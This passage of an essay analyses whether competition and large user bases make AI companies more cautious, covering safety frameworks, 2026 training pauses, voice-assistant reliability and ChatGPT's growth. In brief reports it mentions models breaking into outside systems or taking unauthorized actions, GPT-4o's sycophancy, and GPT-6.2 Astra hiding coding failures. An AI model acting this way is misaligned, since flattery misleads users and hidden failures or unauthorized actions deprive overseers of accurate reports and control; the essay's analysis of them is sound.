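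A later model suggests that the length of the race also matters. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luis Moniz Pereira and colleagues, simulates developers who copy whichever strategy is doing better. If a company can reach a dominant position quickly, those who ignore safety precautions tend to win, and society is worse off. If it takes a long time, careless developers have more chances to suffer setbacks, and in some conditions society is better off if developers take more risks. Schillace believed that weeks could decide the outcome, which would make the race a short one, the kind that careless developers tend to win. He seems to have been wrong about chatbots. Microsoft released its search chatbot six weeks before Google did, but Google kept most of the search market.

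### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some AI companies have since put a version of this reasoning in writing. Their public *safety frameworks* describe the dangerous capabilities they test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they require before training or releasing a model with those capabilities. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted 13 organisations with such a framework, not including Apple. At least six of the 13, including Google and Amazon, indicated that they take other models into account when judging the risk from their own.

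The clearest clause is OpenAI's, added in April 2025, a little over two years after Altman criticised Google for recalibrating. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

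The last condition stops two companies that both have this clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because neither may go below the other. But a third company without the clause could still bring down the level for the whole industry. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, most companies were at 90, and one careless developer released a dangerous model at 50. The others could all drop to 51 and still comply.

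OpenAI has probably not used the clause, since the framework requires an announcement and the company doesn't appear to have made one.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less explicit about lowering safeguards. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards.

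Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training any model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model was safe. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

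Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of what competitors might do, not because of a particular release. Anthropic (2026) also justified the change by saying that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for a single company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the London research institute GovAI, reports a rather negative first reaction to the change but points out that Anthropic was not lowering any safeguard already in place.

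Anthropic's policy also has clauses that work in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all of its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this is the most dangerous situation, because a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

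A reasonable argument for such clauses is that blocking help with a weapon in one model may achieve little if anyone can already get the same help from another. Williams and colleagues doubt that even this argument is reliable. A criminal may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. Companies also know too little about each other's safeguards to compare them with confidence.

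The argument also fails for the ordinary errors of a chatbot or voice assistant, because the harm from bad health advice depends on how many people receive it, as Williams and colleagues point out. Suppose a startup has a million users and its chatbot gives seriously harmful advice to one in 10,000 of them each year, or 100 people. If a company with 600 million users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, another 60,000 people a year will get harmful advice, even though the startup was careless first. Imitating a careless competitor is much more harmful when the imitator has a large installed base.

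The frameworks are mainly about catastrophic harms, so they do not set reliability standards for a voice assistant. But Google applied much the same logic to Bard without any written clause. A public policy at least commits the company to explaining itself, and it may carry a legal risk. If a company recognises a danger, takes precautions and then weakens them to keep up with a rival, it will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

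### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, the first time it had done so on safety grounds. A simple race model of competition would not predict this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision: the company's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, and an unreleased model called Astra seemed to have reached the highest level of cyberattack risk in OpenAI's risk framework. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards.

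Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. It kept some of that training on hold until it had reviewed the training environments or improved its monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). So two close rivals accepted some delay within the same summer.

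These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't eliminate caution, but they were short and partial, which kept their cost low. If a year's delay costs the company in the earlier example 4 (1 in lost gains and 3 in lost business), a two-week pause costs about 0.15. The expected cost of a public failure was 2, so the pause is worthwhile if it reduces that cost by at least 8%. A full year's delay would cost twice the expected cost of the failure it was meant to prevent. Under competition this strong, a company can stop for a few weeks to fix a known problem, but it can't wait years for a product to become reliable.

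People at the companies seem to agree that longer delays would require coordination. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system that could slow development. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries". Such appeals are convenient for a company that would rather not slow down alone, but we would also expect them from people who sincerely believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

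The installed base had little visible influence on either decision. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work on unreleased models because those models had behaved dangerously or might soon be capable of it, not because customers had complained. OpenAI kept working on products for its existing customers throughout the pause.

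## Whether waiting produced a more reliable assistant

Waiting for years gives a company's rivals time to win over its users, so it makes sense only if it leads to a better product. Almost nobody outside the companies has counted how often the new assistants succeed, though this should be possible now that people use all three generative upgrades at home or on their phones. Most published counts are for the old assistants.

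### How the upgrades reached existing users

Amazon began early access to Alexa+ in the United States in late March 2025, giving priority to owners of certain Echo Show smart displays. Anyone who disliked it could go back to the old Alexa. In February 2026, Amazon opened it to everyone in the country. The full version costs $19.99 a month on its own but is free with Amazon's Prime subscription (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*).

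Amazon followed similar steps abroad. Canada had early access from November 2025 and a general launch in June 2026 (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*). British users got a web version in July (Wilmot, 2026, *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK*). Early access in Japan began on 29 October 2026, 19 months after the first Americans got Alexa+. Early access there is free, but people without Prime will later pay 3,000 yen a month (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

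Users could also lose the upgrade when early access ended. In Canada, people without Prime now have to pay C$27.99 a month or use a text version with usage limits. One of them commented under Quintet's article that Amazon had emailed to say the speaker would, in the commenter's words, "become stupid again" in 30 days.

Google had offered Gemini as an option on Android phones since February 2024. It planned to remove the old assistant in 2025, but postponed the removal to March 2026 and then to 4 September, Sharma reported. In *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (2026), the journalist Hadlee Simons wrote that by the end of that month he could no longer find the option to switch back to the old assistant on any of three phones.

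Google set the schedule by type of device. Watches, headphones and Android Auto, which puts a phone's apps on a car's screen, lose the old assistant when the phone does. Cars with Google's software built in, televisions and home speakers keep it, according to ANI's *Google Assistant Shutdown* (2026). The speakers have their own upgrade, Gemini for Home, which Gizmodo described as in early access, as Alexa+ was at the time.

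Apple released Siri AI in September 2026 as an English-only beta with a waitlist. 9to5Mac reported that Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, and that it limits use of some server-based features, with higher limits for most paying iCloud+ customers. The list of supported devices that Apple (2026) published in June did not include the HomePod smart speaker.

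In the European Union, people can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset but not on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors. Apple says regulators rejected every solution it proposed for supporting other assistants safely. According to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026), Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thinks Apple is using the delay to pressure the European Commission and that it will last at least five more months. Neither explanation involves how often Siri AI makes mistakes.

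### What a staged release protects against

Some stages of these releases had purposes other than catching errors. The table gives the main risk that each kind of stage limits. The companies haven't explained most of the stages, so these risks are inferred from how each kind works.

| Step | Used for | Main risk it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in with a way back | Alexa+, Gemini on phones | Regressions for people who rely on the old assistant |
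| Waitlist | Siri AI | Overloaded servers, and faults that reach everyone at once |
| Beta label | Siri AI | Users expecting more than the product can do |
| One language or country at a time | Alexa+, Siri AI | Errors in languages the company has tested less |
| Separate schedules for cars and speakers | Gemini | Failures where people have no screen or free hand |
| Subscription or usage limit | Alexa+, Siri AI | High running costs |

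Apple seems to have used its waitlist largely to manage server capacity. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neue Siri* that a test version of iOS 27 let Apple send each device its own estimate of the wait and adjust that estimate according to server load. Apple could also use the list to stop admitting people if it found a serious fault, but nothing suggests that it did.

A staged release improves reliability only if the company measures each stage and is prepared to stop. Volunteers are a poor sample because they tend to be enthusiasts, and those who have the worst experience leave. Suppose 100 households try an upgrade, which works well for 70 and badly for 30, and 20 of the unhappy ones switch back. The company will then see 70 of the remaining 80 households doing well, or 88%, when the true figure is 70%.

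A better method is to assign the new version at random to some of the people who agree to try it, and compare them with the rest. This needs surprisingly little data. If an assistant fails on a share *p* of requests and the company wants to detect a change of *δ*, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *p*(1 − *p*)/*δ²*

requests. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If failures rise from 5% to 5.5%, *n* is about 31,000. With three requests a day per household, 10,400 households in each group would supply that many in a single day.

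A real test would take longer, because requests from one household resemble each other and people need time to change their habits, but it would still take weeks rather than years. The company must also be able to recognise a failure. It can guess that something went wrong when a user repeats a command or cancels an action, but a user who believes a false answer does neither.

Amazon, Apple and Google are well placed to run such tests and probably have. None of them appears to have published success rates for the old and new assistants side by side.

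### What the companies report

Amazon has published figures on use instead. According to those quoted in Quintet's article, people in Canada's early access period used Alexa+ twice as often as the old Alexa, used its smart home features 60% more and asked for recipes five times as often. Automated Home reports a similar claim from early 2026, that tens of millions of people were using Alexa+ and having two to three times as many conversations with it each week.

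These figures suggest that many people found the new assistant worth talking to, but they don't measure its reliability. If people repeat a command until it works, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate. A fall in the success rate from 95% to 59% would therefore increase the number of smart home commands by about 60% even if nobody wanted to do anything new. Retries probably don't explain the increase in Canada, where recipe requests grew much more, but a count of requests can't rule them out.

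Google's claims for its speakers are mostly examples. Google's *Gemini for Home* describes a user upstairs who says they are about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove. The assistant turns on the kitchen lights downstairs. The old assistant would probably have needed the name of the room or the lamp. The example shows what the software can do when it works, but Google gives no failure rate with it.

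### What reviewers and users found

Reviews of Siri AI are fairly good, though most date from before its public release. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compared the old and new versions on everyday tasks for about two weeks. In one test, the reviewer set a 7:30 alarm, asked what other alarms were around that time, and then asked Siri AI to turn those on too. It found the ones at 7:33 and 7:36 and switched them on. The review called the new version "a clear step up" but unfinished, with a couple of its most advertised features still disappointing. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was happier after more than a month with the beta, but described himself as a casual user who mostly wanted a replacement for search.

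Some testers had more trouble. In *Siri AI broken* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum, one complained in July that nothing they tried made Siri AI work, and Apple's staff asked for a bug report. Such faults are normal in a test version and are weak evidence of the released version's reliability.

Alexa+ has had a rougher reception, particularly for tasks that the old Alexa did well. Martin Thalberg tried it in Germany and went back to the old Alexa after a week. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he reported that turning on a light seemed very slow and that the assistant confused rooms and devices. When he named a lamp and a brightness, it tried to turn up the heating.

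Thalberg also said he had preferred the old reply, "I don't know how to help you with that", to a system that misunderstands simple commands. A command-based assistant that can't match a request usually does nothing, whereas a language model tends to find some action that fits. The wrong action is only an annoyance with a lamp, but it could be dangerous with a heater or a door lock.

*4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) collected similar complaints from Reddit. One user had to repeat the command to turn off the lights in the morning. When asked to turn off a light in ten minutes, Alexa+ kept creating and confirming a routine without carrying it out. Another user asked for the local post office and got the address of a law firm in the next town. A commenter under Quintet's article had a device named "white noise", and after Alexa upgraded itself, it only played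 music of that name when asked for the device.

In both the lamp and the white noise machine errors, the model seems to have picked the wrong service for the request. Luu Tran and his team at Amazon had found picking the right service the hardest step.

A test by matter-smarthome's *AI Trend* found a less obvious fault. The testers had Alexa build a morning routine and then asked it to turn on the lights only if it was still dark at 7:30. Alexa confirmed the change, but the app showed that it had applied the condition to every device in the routine. On a second attempt, Alexa deleted the condition. A user who trusted the spoken confirmation would have noticed the error only when the rest of the routine failed to run on a bright morning.

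Google's new assistant has drawn milder versions of the same complaints. In *New voice assistants are officially a whiff for now*, a Gizmodo reviewer who had used Gemini for Home for a couple of months shared the general lack of enthusiasm.

Simons reported complaints from Reddit users that the old assistant had been more reliable on phones for smart home controls and routines. The Gemini app is certainly less reliable when the connection fails, because it has no equivalent of the commands that Google Assistant could carry out offline, such as setting a timer.

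*One Year In, Your AI Voice Assistant Still Can't Do Its Job* (Cohen, 2026) relays two careful assessments, though the account is second-hand and Cohen appears to be an AI writer. Consumer Reports reportedly found that Alexa+ still had buggy controls and a slower app than its competitors. Two journalists from The Verge reportedly found Gemini for Home slower than the old assistant and often unable to control devices it should have recognized.

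People whose lights work seldom post about it, so we can't tell from Reddit complaints how common these failures are. The old assistants also had plenty of angry users. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful* describes people pleading with their speakers to turn on the bedroom lights, and calls Google Home particularly messy. Still, the complaints about Alexa+ come from several independent people and concern the same few tasks, so it is hard to believe that Amazon avoided regressions in its most familiar functions.

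### Two faults that Amazon confirmed

In autumn 2026, some people reported that Alexa+ had repeated the syllable "la" for minutes. One said the assistant got stuck mid-sentence, and another said the repetition lasted ten minutes. Amazon confirmed the fault and said it affected a small number of users, according to PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát*. The company was already releasing a fix but did not say when it would finish.

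Amazon did not say what "a small number" meant. If Alexa+ had 30 million users and the fault affected one in 10,000, that would be 3,000 people. Amazon did not explain the cause, but the repeated syllables also appeared in the written transcript of the Second Life conversation, which suggests that the problem was in the generated text and not only in the voice. Language models can get stuck repeating themselves because each repetition makes another more likely.

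In June, a family reported noises like breathing and an animal's growl while Alexa was counting. Amazon said on 2 July that it had fixed the fault and traced it to the text-to-speech model.

Neither fault seems to have hurt anyone, and both were easy to notice. But they show that more than two years of work before release had not removed every strange failure, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on rare events. Amazon learned of them at least partly from user complaints.

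### The few counted results

The best independent counts of correct answers are for the old assistants. In January 2025, the blogger Paul Kafasis asked Siri who had won each of the 58 Super Bowls played by then. Siri got 20 right (34%) and wrongly credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 victories, according to MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025). The test covers only one narrow type of question, but the questions are simple and have known answers.

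The Loup Ventures tests were much broader and also show how quickly the old software was improving. Between July 2018 and August 2019, Siri's score rose from 79% to 83%, Google Assistant's from 86% to 93% and Alexa's from 61% to 80%, according to MacRumors' *Siri Answers 83% of Questions Correctly in Test* (2019). Alexa's error rate nearly halved in just over a year without a generative upgrade. A fair test would compare Alexa+ with what the old Alexa might have become by now, as well as with the Alexa of 2022.

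Nobody appears to have published a similar 800-question test of the rebuilt assistants. Stuff's *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini* put ten questions to each, which is enough to show the style of their answers but far too few to measure accuracy. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, and one that is right 99% of the time has a 90% chance, so both could get a perfect score even though the first makes ten times as many mistakes.

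The most detailed numbers on Alexa+ still come from Mehta and colleagues at Amazon and cover only video search. There is no public success rate for timers, lights and music to compare with the 90% that Mahmood and colleagues measured for timers on the old Alexa.

### What the delay bought

Even if Alexa+ or Siri AI turned out to be excellent, this would not show that waiting had improved it. The language models available in 2026 are much better than those of 2022, and a company that had released an assistant in 2023 could have switched to them as well.

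One could separate the two effects by running the software that Amazon built around its model in 2023 with a 2026 model, then doing the reverse. The table illustrates this with invented success rates on a fixed set of household requests.

| | 2023 model | 2026 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 surrounding software | 70% | 88% |
| 2026 surrounding software | 80% | 94% |

The success rate rises by 24 percentage points. The better model accounts for 14 to 18 of these, depending on which software it runs with, and Amazon's engineering accounts for the other 6 to 10. Only the engineering could count as a benefit of waiting, and Amazon might have done some of it just as well after a limited release.

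A company could test more directly whether waiting makes an assistant more reliable by giving the same model to two similar groups of users, one immediately and one after a year of further private work. It would then compare the errors in each group's first month. It would also have to count the errors the first group encountered during that year, since those result from releasing early.

Error rates at each stage of release would also help. If Alexa+ failed on 10% of basic commands in private testing in 2024, 4% when early access began and 3% when it opened to all Americans, then most of the improvement came before early access. If the rates were 10%, 9% and 3%, early users were probably more useful than the wait. Amazon should have the records to work this out.

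Amazon's launches abroad offer another rough comparison. In November 2026, Alexa+ had been learning from American homes for 20 months and from Japanese homes for a few days or weeks. If it made many more mistakes in Japan while using similar models, that would suggest that Amazon learns things from real use that it misses in private testing. Differences between the languages would make the result harder to interpret, but the old Alexa's performance on the same tasks in both countries could serve as a baseline.

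Without such numbers, the case for waiting is strongest for Apple. It spared iPhone users at least one bad release by withholding the unreliable features of March 2025, and reviewers were fairly pleased with the version that replaced them. But the improvement came more from rebuilding Siri and using Google's models than from polishing the first version. It is also hard to tell whether Apple got the best result because it waited longest, since it had the newest models to work with and was tested on different tasks. Most tests of Siri AI involve alarms, searches and messages on a phone, while the complaints about Alexa+ and Gemini for Home are mainly about lights and plugs.

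Amazon's wait looks less successful. Prasad and his colleagues had justified it by saying that simple commands had to keep working almost every time, and those are what users now complain about most. The Alexa that Amazon showed in 2023 might well have been much worse, so the delay probably prevented some failures. But it did not deliver the reliability that was supposed to justify it, and for people like Thalberg, being able to go back mattered more than the extra months of preparation.

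### What users lost by waiting

People who kept the old assistants still got wrong answers in the meantime, such as Siri's list of Super Bowl winners, and still had to phrase commands in ways the software recognised. In the homes that Mahmood and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's success rate on general questions was 12 percentage points higher than Alexa's. The sample was small, but if the gap is real, someone who asked Alexa one such question a day during the 28 months before Alexa+ missed about 100 good answers.

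Most people could get those answers by opening ChatGPT on a phone, so they mainly lost convenience. The loss was greater for people who depend on speech because they can't easily see a screen or type. A chatbot in another app also could not operate their lamps or, in most cases, search their messages.

Some users are still waiting, including iPhone owners in the European Union and people elsewhere who would have to buy a newer phone to get Siri AI.

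## Whether startups become cautious as they grow

ChatGPT had no users when OpenAI released it. Four years later, it has far more than the 700 million people who used Google Assistant in 2022. If a large installed base makes a company more careful, OpenAI should have become more careful over those years.

### From no users to 1.2 billion

Sam Altman announced in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that he expected it to reach 700 million that week, up from 500 million at the end of March and four times the number a year earlier (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Keyword reported 800 million that October, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported 900 million the following February. By early November 2026 the figure was 1.2 billion, 200 million more than two months earlier,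 according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with one of the company's product leads.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| November 2022 | 0 at release |
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | About 175 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1 billion |
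| November 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT matched Google Assistant's 2022 user total around August 2025. ChatGPT's count is stricter, because Google's included people who used the assistant only once a month. About 250 million people a week now speak to ChatGPT, including those who only dictate, so OpenAI also runs a large voice product.

A public failure could now lose OpenAI some of its paying users and advertising revenue. It has over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

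But ChatGPT's users can switch by opening another app, so the same rule gives OpenAI a reason to hurry. CTV News reported that OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users sooner but faced increased competition. OpenAI should therefore be more careful than it was in 2022, but much less patient than Apple.

### The update that flattered people

The best evidence of growing caution began with a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI started releasing on 24 April 2025. The new version tried too hard to please users, a behaviour usually called *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

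In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses by combining several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened the influence of the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

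OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. The automated results looked good, but no test that could influence a launch measured it. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions. It released the update because of the users' reaction, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

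OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a huge number of people to the update.

OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update fits the idea that a company with many users takes faults seriously, but Microsoft also took faults in its Bing chatbot seriously in 2023, when Bing had few users to lose. The events before OpenAI's release fit the idea less well. Feedback from users trained the model to flatter people, and a test with users persuaded the company to release it. A bigger trial would only have shown more precisely that people liked the update.

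The promises OpenAI made afterwards are better evidence. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases. It now promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if users' ratings looked good. It also planned to add an opt-in test phase to some launches, give more weight to its expert testers, and announce small updates along with their known faults. OpenAI's explanation, that "so many people now depend on our models", is almost exactly the mechanism that Amazon's and Google's employees had described.

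Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was more critical. He pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy, so the company had released a model that didn't meet a standard it had already set.

### What OpenAI postponed

OpenAI has also delayed several products. In June 2024 it put off a new voice mode for ChatGPT by a month, saying it needed the time "to reach our bar to launch". It wanted the model to get better at refusing certain content, and it needed enough servers for millions of people. It then released the voice mode to a small group of subscribers first. Amazon and Apple described their delays in similar terms, but theirs lasted years.

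In the summer of 2025, Altman twice postponed releasing a model that anyone would be able to download and run. The second time, he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests, because it could not take the model back once people had copies. That was a sensible reason to wait, but it would apply equally to a company with no users.

The protections for teenagers owe more to ChatGPT's size. After introducing parental controls, OpenAI added software that uses people's behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18 and applies stricter settings if they are. A chatbot with a few thousand adult hobbyists would not have needed such software. In October 2025 Altman said that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December, but OpenAI missed that date, saying it wanted to estimate ages more accurately first. Lawsuits and attention from politicians also pushed OpenAI towards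 caution, so it is hard to say how much of it came from customers.

### Racing with a billion users

On other occasions OpenAI seems to have become less careful as it grew. It unveiled GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to look for dangers in OpenAI's latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. The company said that automation had made its tests more efficient, which may be true but seems unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

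In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3, the same phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, though it said it had been working on the model for months.

The pace in 2026 was faster still. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to a headline in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It was still correcting test results when it announced the larger GPT-6 Astra in early September. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. That was a good reason to change the figure, but a company in less of a hurry would have done so before publishing it.

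OpenAI also showed caution in the same launch. According to Vellum, it restarted the large training run it had paused that summer only after securing the systems involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company then released the model to some organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. However, the delay came from the model's skill at breaking into computers. More capable models call for more care whoever makes them, so the growth of ChatGPT's audience need not be the reason OpenAI became more careful over the same period.

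OpenAI had promised to let deception block a launch. In November 2026, it released GPT-6.2 Astra even though its own tests had found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures, according to *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026), which cites The New Stack. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It had promised to consider such problems, without naming a limit, and a rise from 1% to 2% would be much less alarming than one from 20% to 40%. But without a stated limit, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what would have been bad enough to stop the release.

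### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

GPT-6.2 Astra also did badly on a test of whether models admit what they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks each model thousands of hard factual questions, on subjects from law to engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, in which the model can't search the web or use other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted.

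If *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions not attempted, the hallucination rate is

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 70 questions out of 100 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 12 has a hallucination rate of 60%, although it answered only 18% of all the questions wrongly.

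The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The other rates in the table are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column multiplies each rate by the share of questions the model did not get right.

| Model | Company | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers, share of all questions |
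| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 65% to 79% | 59% | 12% to 21% |

(The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. GPT-6.2 Astra came second for accuracy to a model that scored 79%, so its own accuracy must lie between the two.)

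The comparison covers only three companies, which differ in much more than their number of users, so it can't show whether having 1.2 billion users has made OpenAI more careful about false answers. Google has an enormous installed base and the lowest rates of false answers, which fits the theory that a large user base encourages caution. OpenAI's installed base is also enormous, but its rate is the highest. Anthropic has far fewer consumers than either, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same rate as GPT-6 Astra.

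Rates also change much faster than installed bases do. OpenAI's rate rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and rose again with GPT-6.2, while ChatGPT gained users throughout. Google's rate fell 38 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Changes in training seem a likelier cause of such swings than changes in the number of customers.

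Even for a single model, the rate depends on how the firm runs the test. Gemini 4 Argon scored 15% on an older set of questions and 4% on the newer one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11% when set to reason at length but 4% at a medium setting. ChatGPT users can let it search the web, which the test forbids, and many use other models or settings. OpenAI's own measure, which it changed to 2%, gives a very different result for GPT-6 Astra. Error rates in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, measured the same way every few months since 2022, would be much better evidence.

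### When users resist a safer model

So far, the assumption has been that existing users push a company towards caution. They can also push against it. On 7 August 2025, the week ChatGPT was approaching 700 million users, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most people's menus. In OpenAI's tests for sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. (GPT-4o here means the version without the April update, but it still flattered people more than GPT-5 did.)

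Many users were furious. Some wrote on Reddit that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and within a week or so OpenAI had restored it and made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI said its tests showed that the change had not increased sycophancy. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

The protests were only partly about flattery. GPT-5's answers were often shorter, and on the first day a fault in the software that chose between versions made it seem worse than it was. People had also built working habits around GPT-4o. These are ordinary complaints about regressions, and a company that had learned to fear regressions would have kept the old model available from the start, as Google did when it made Gemini optional. OpenAI had as many users as Google Assistant but switched most of them in a day,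 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large user base makes a company careful.

OpenAI sometimes went ahead with changes despite users' objections. In September 2025 it began passing emotionally sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a more careful model, and it continued after users complained that they were no longer getting the model they had chosen. Protests delayed the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT by six months, but OpenAI removed it in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

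A safety measure also inconveniences more people when a product has more users. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of a product's 800 million users are under 18, and that software correctly classifies 95% of minors and 95% of adults. It would protect 76 million teenagers, miss 4 million, and place 36 million adults under restrictions meant for children. The company will hear more complaints from those adults than thanks from the teenagers.

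### Which harms customers can restrain

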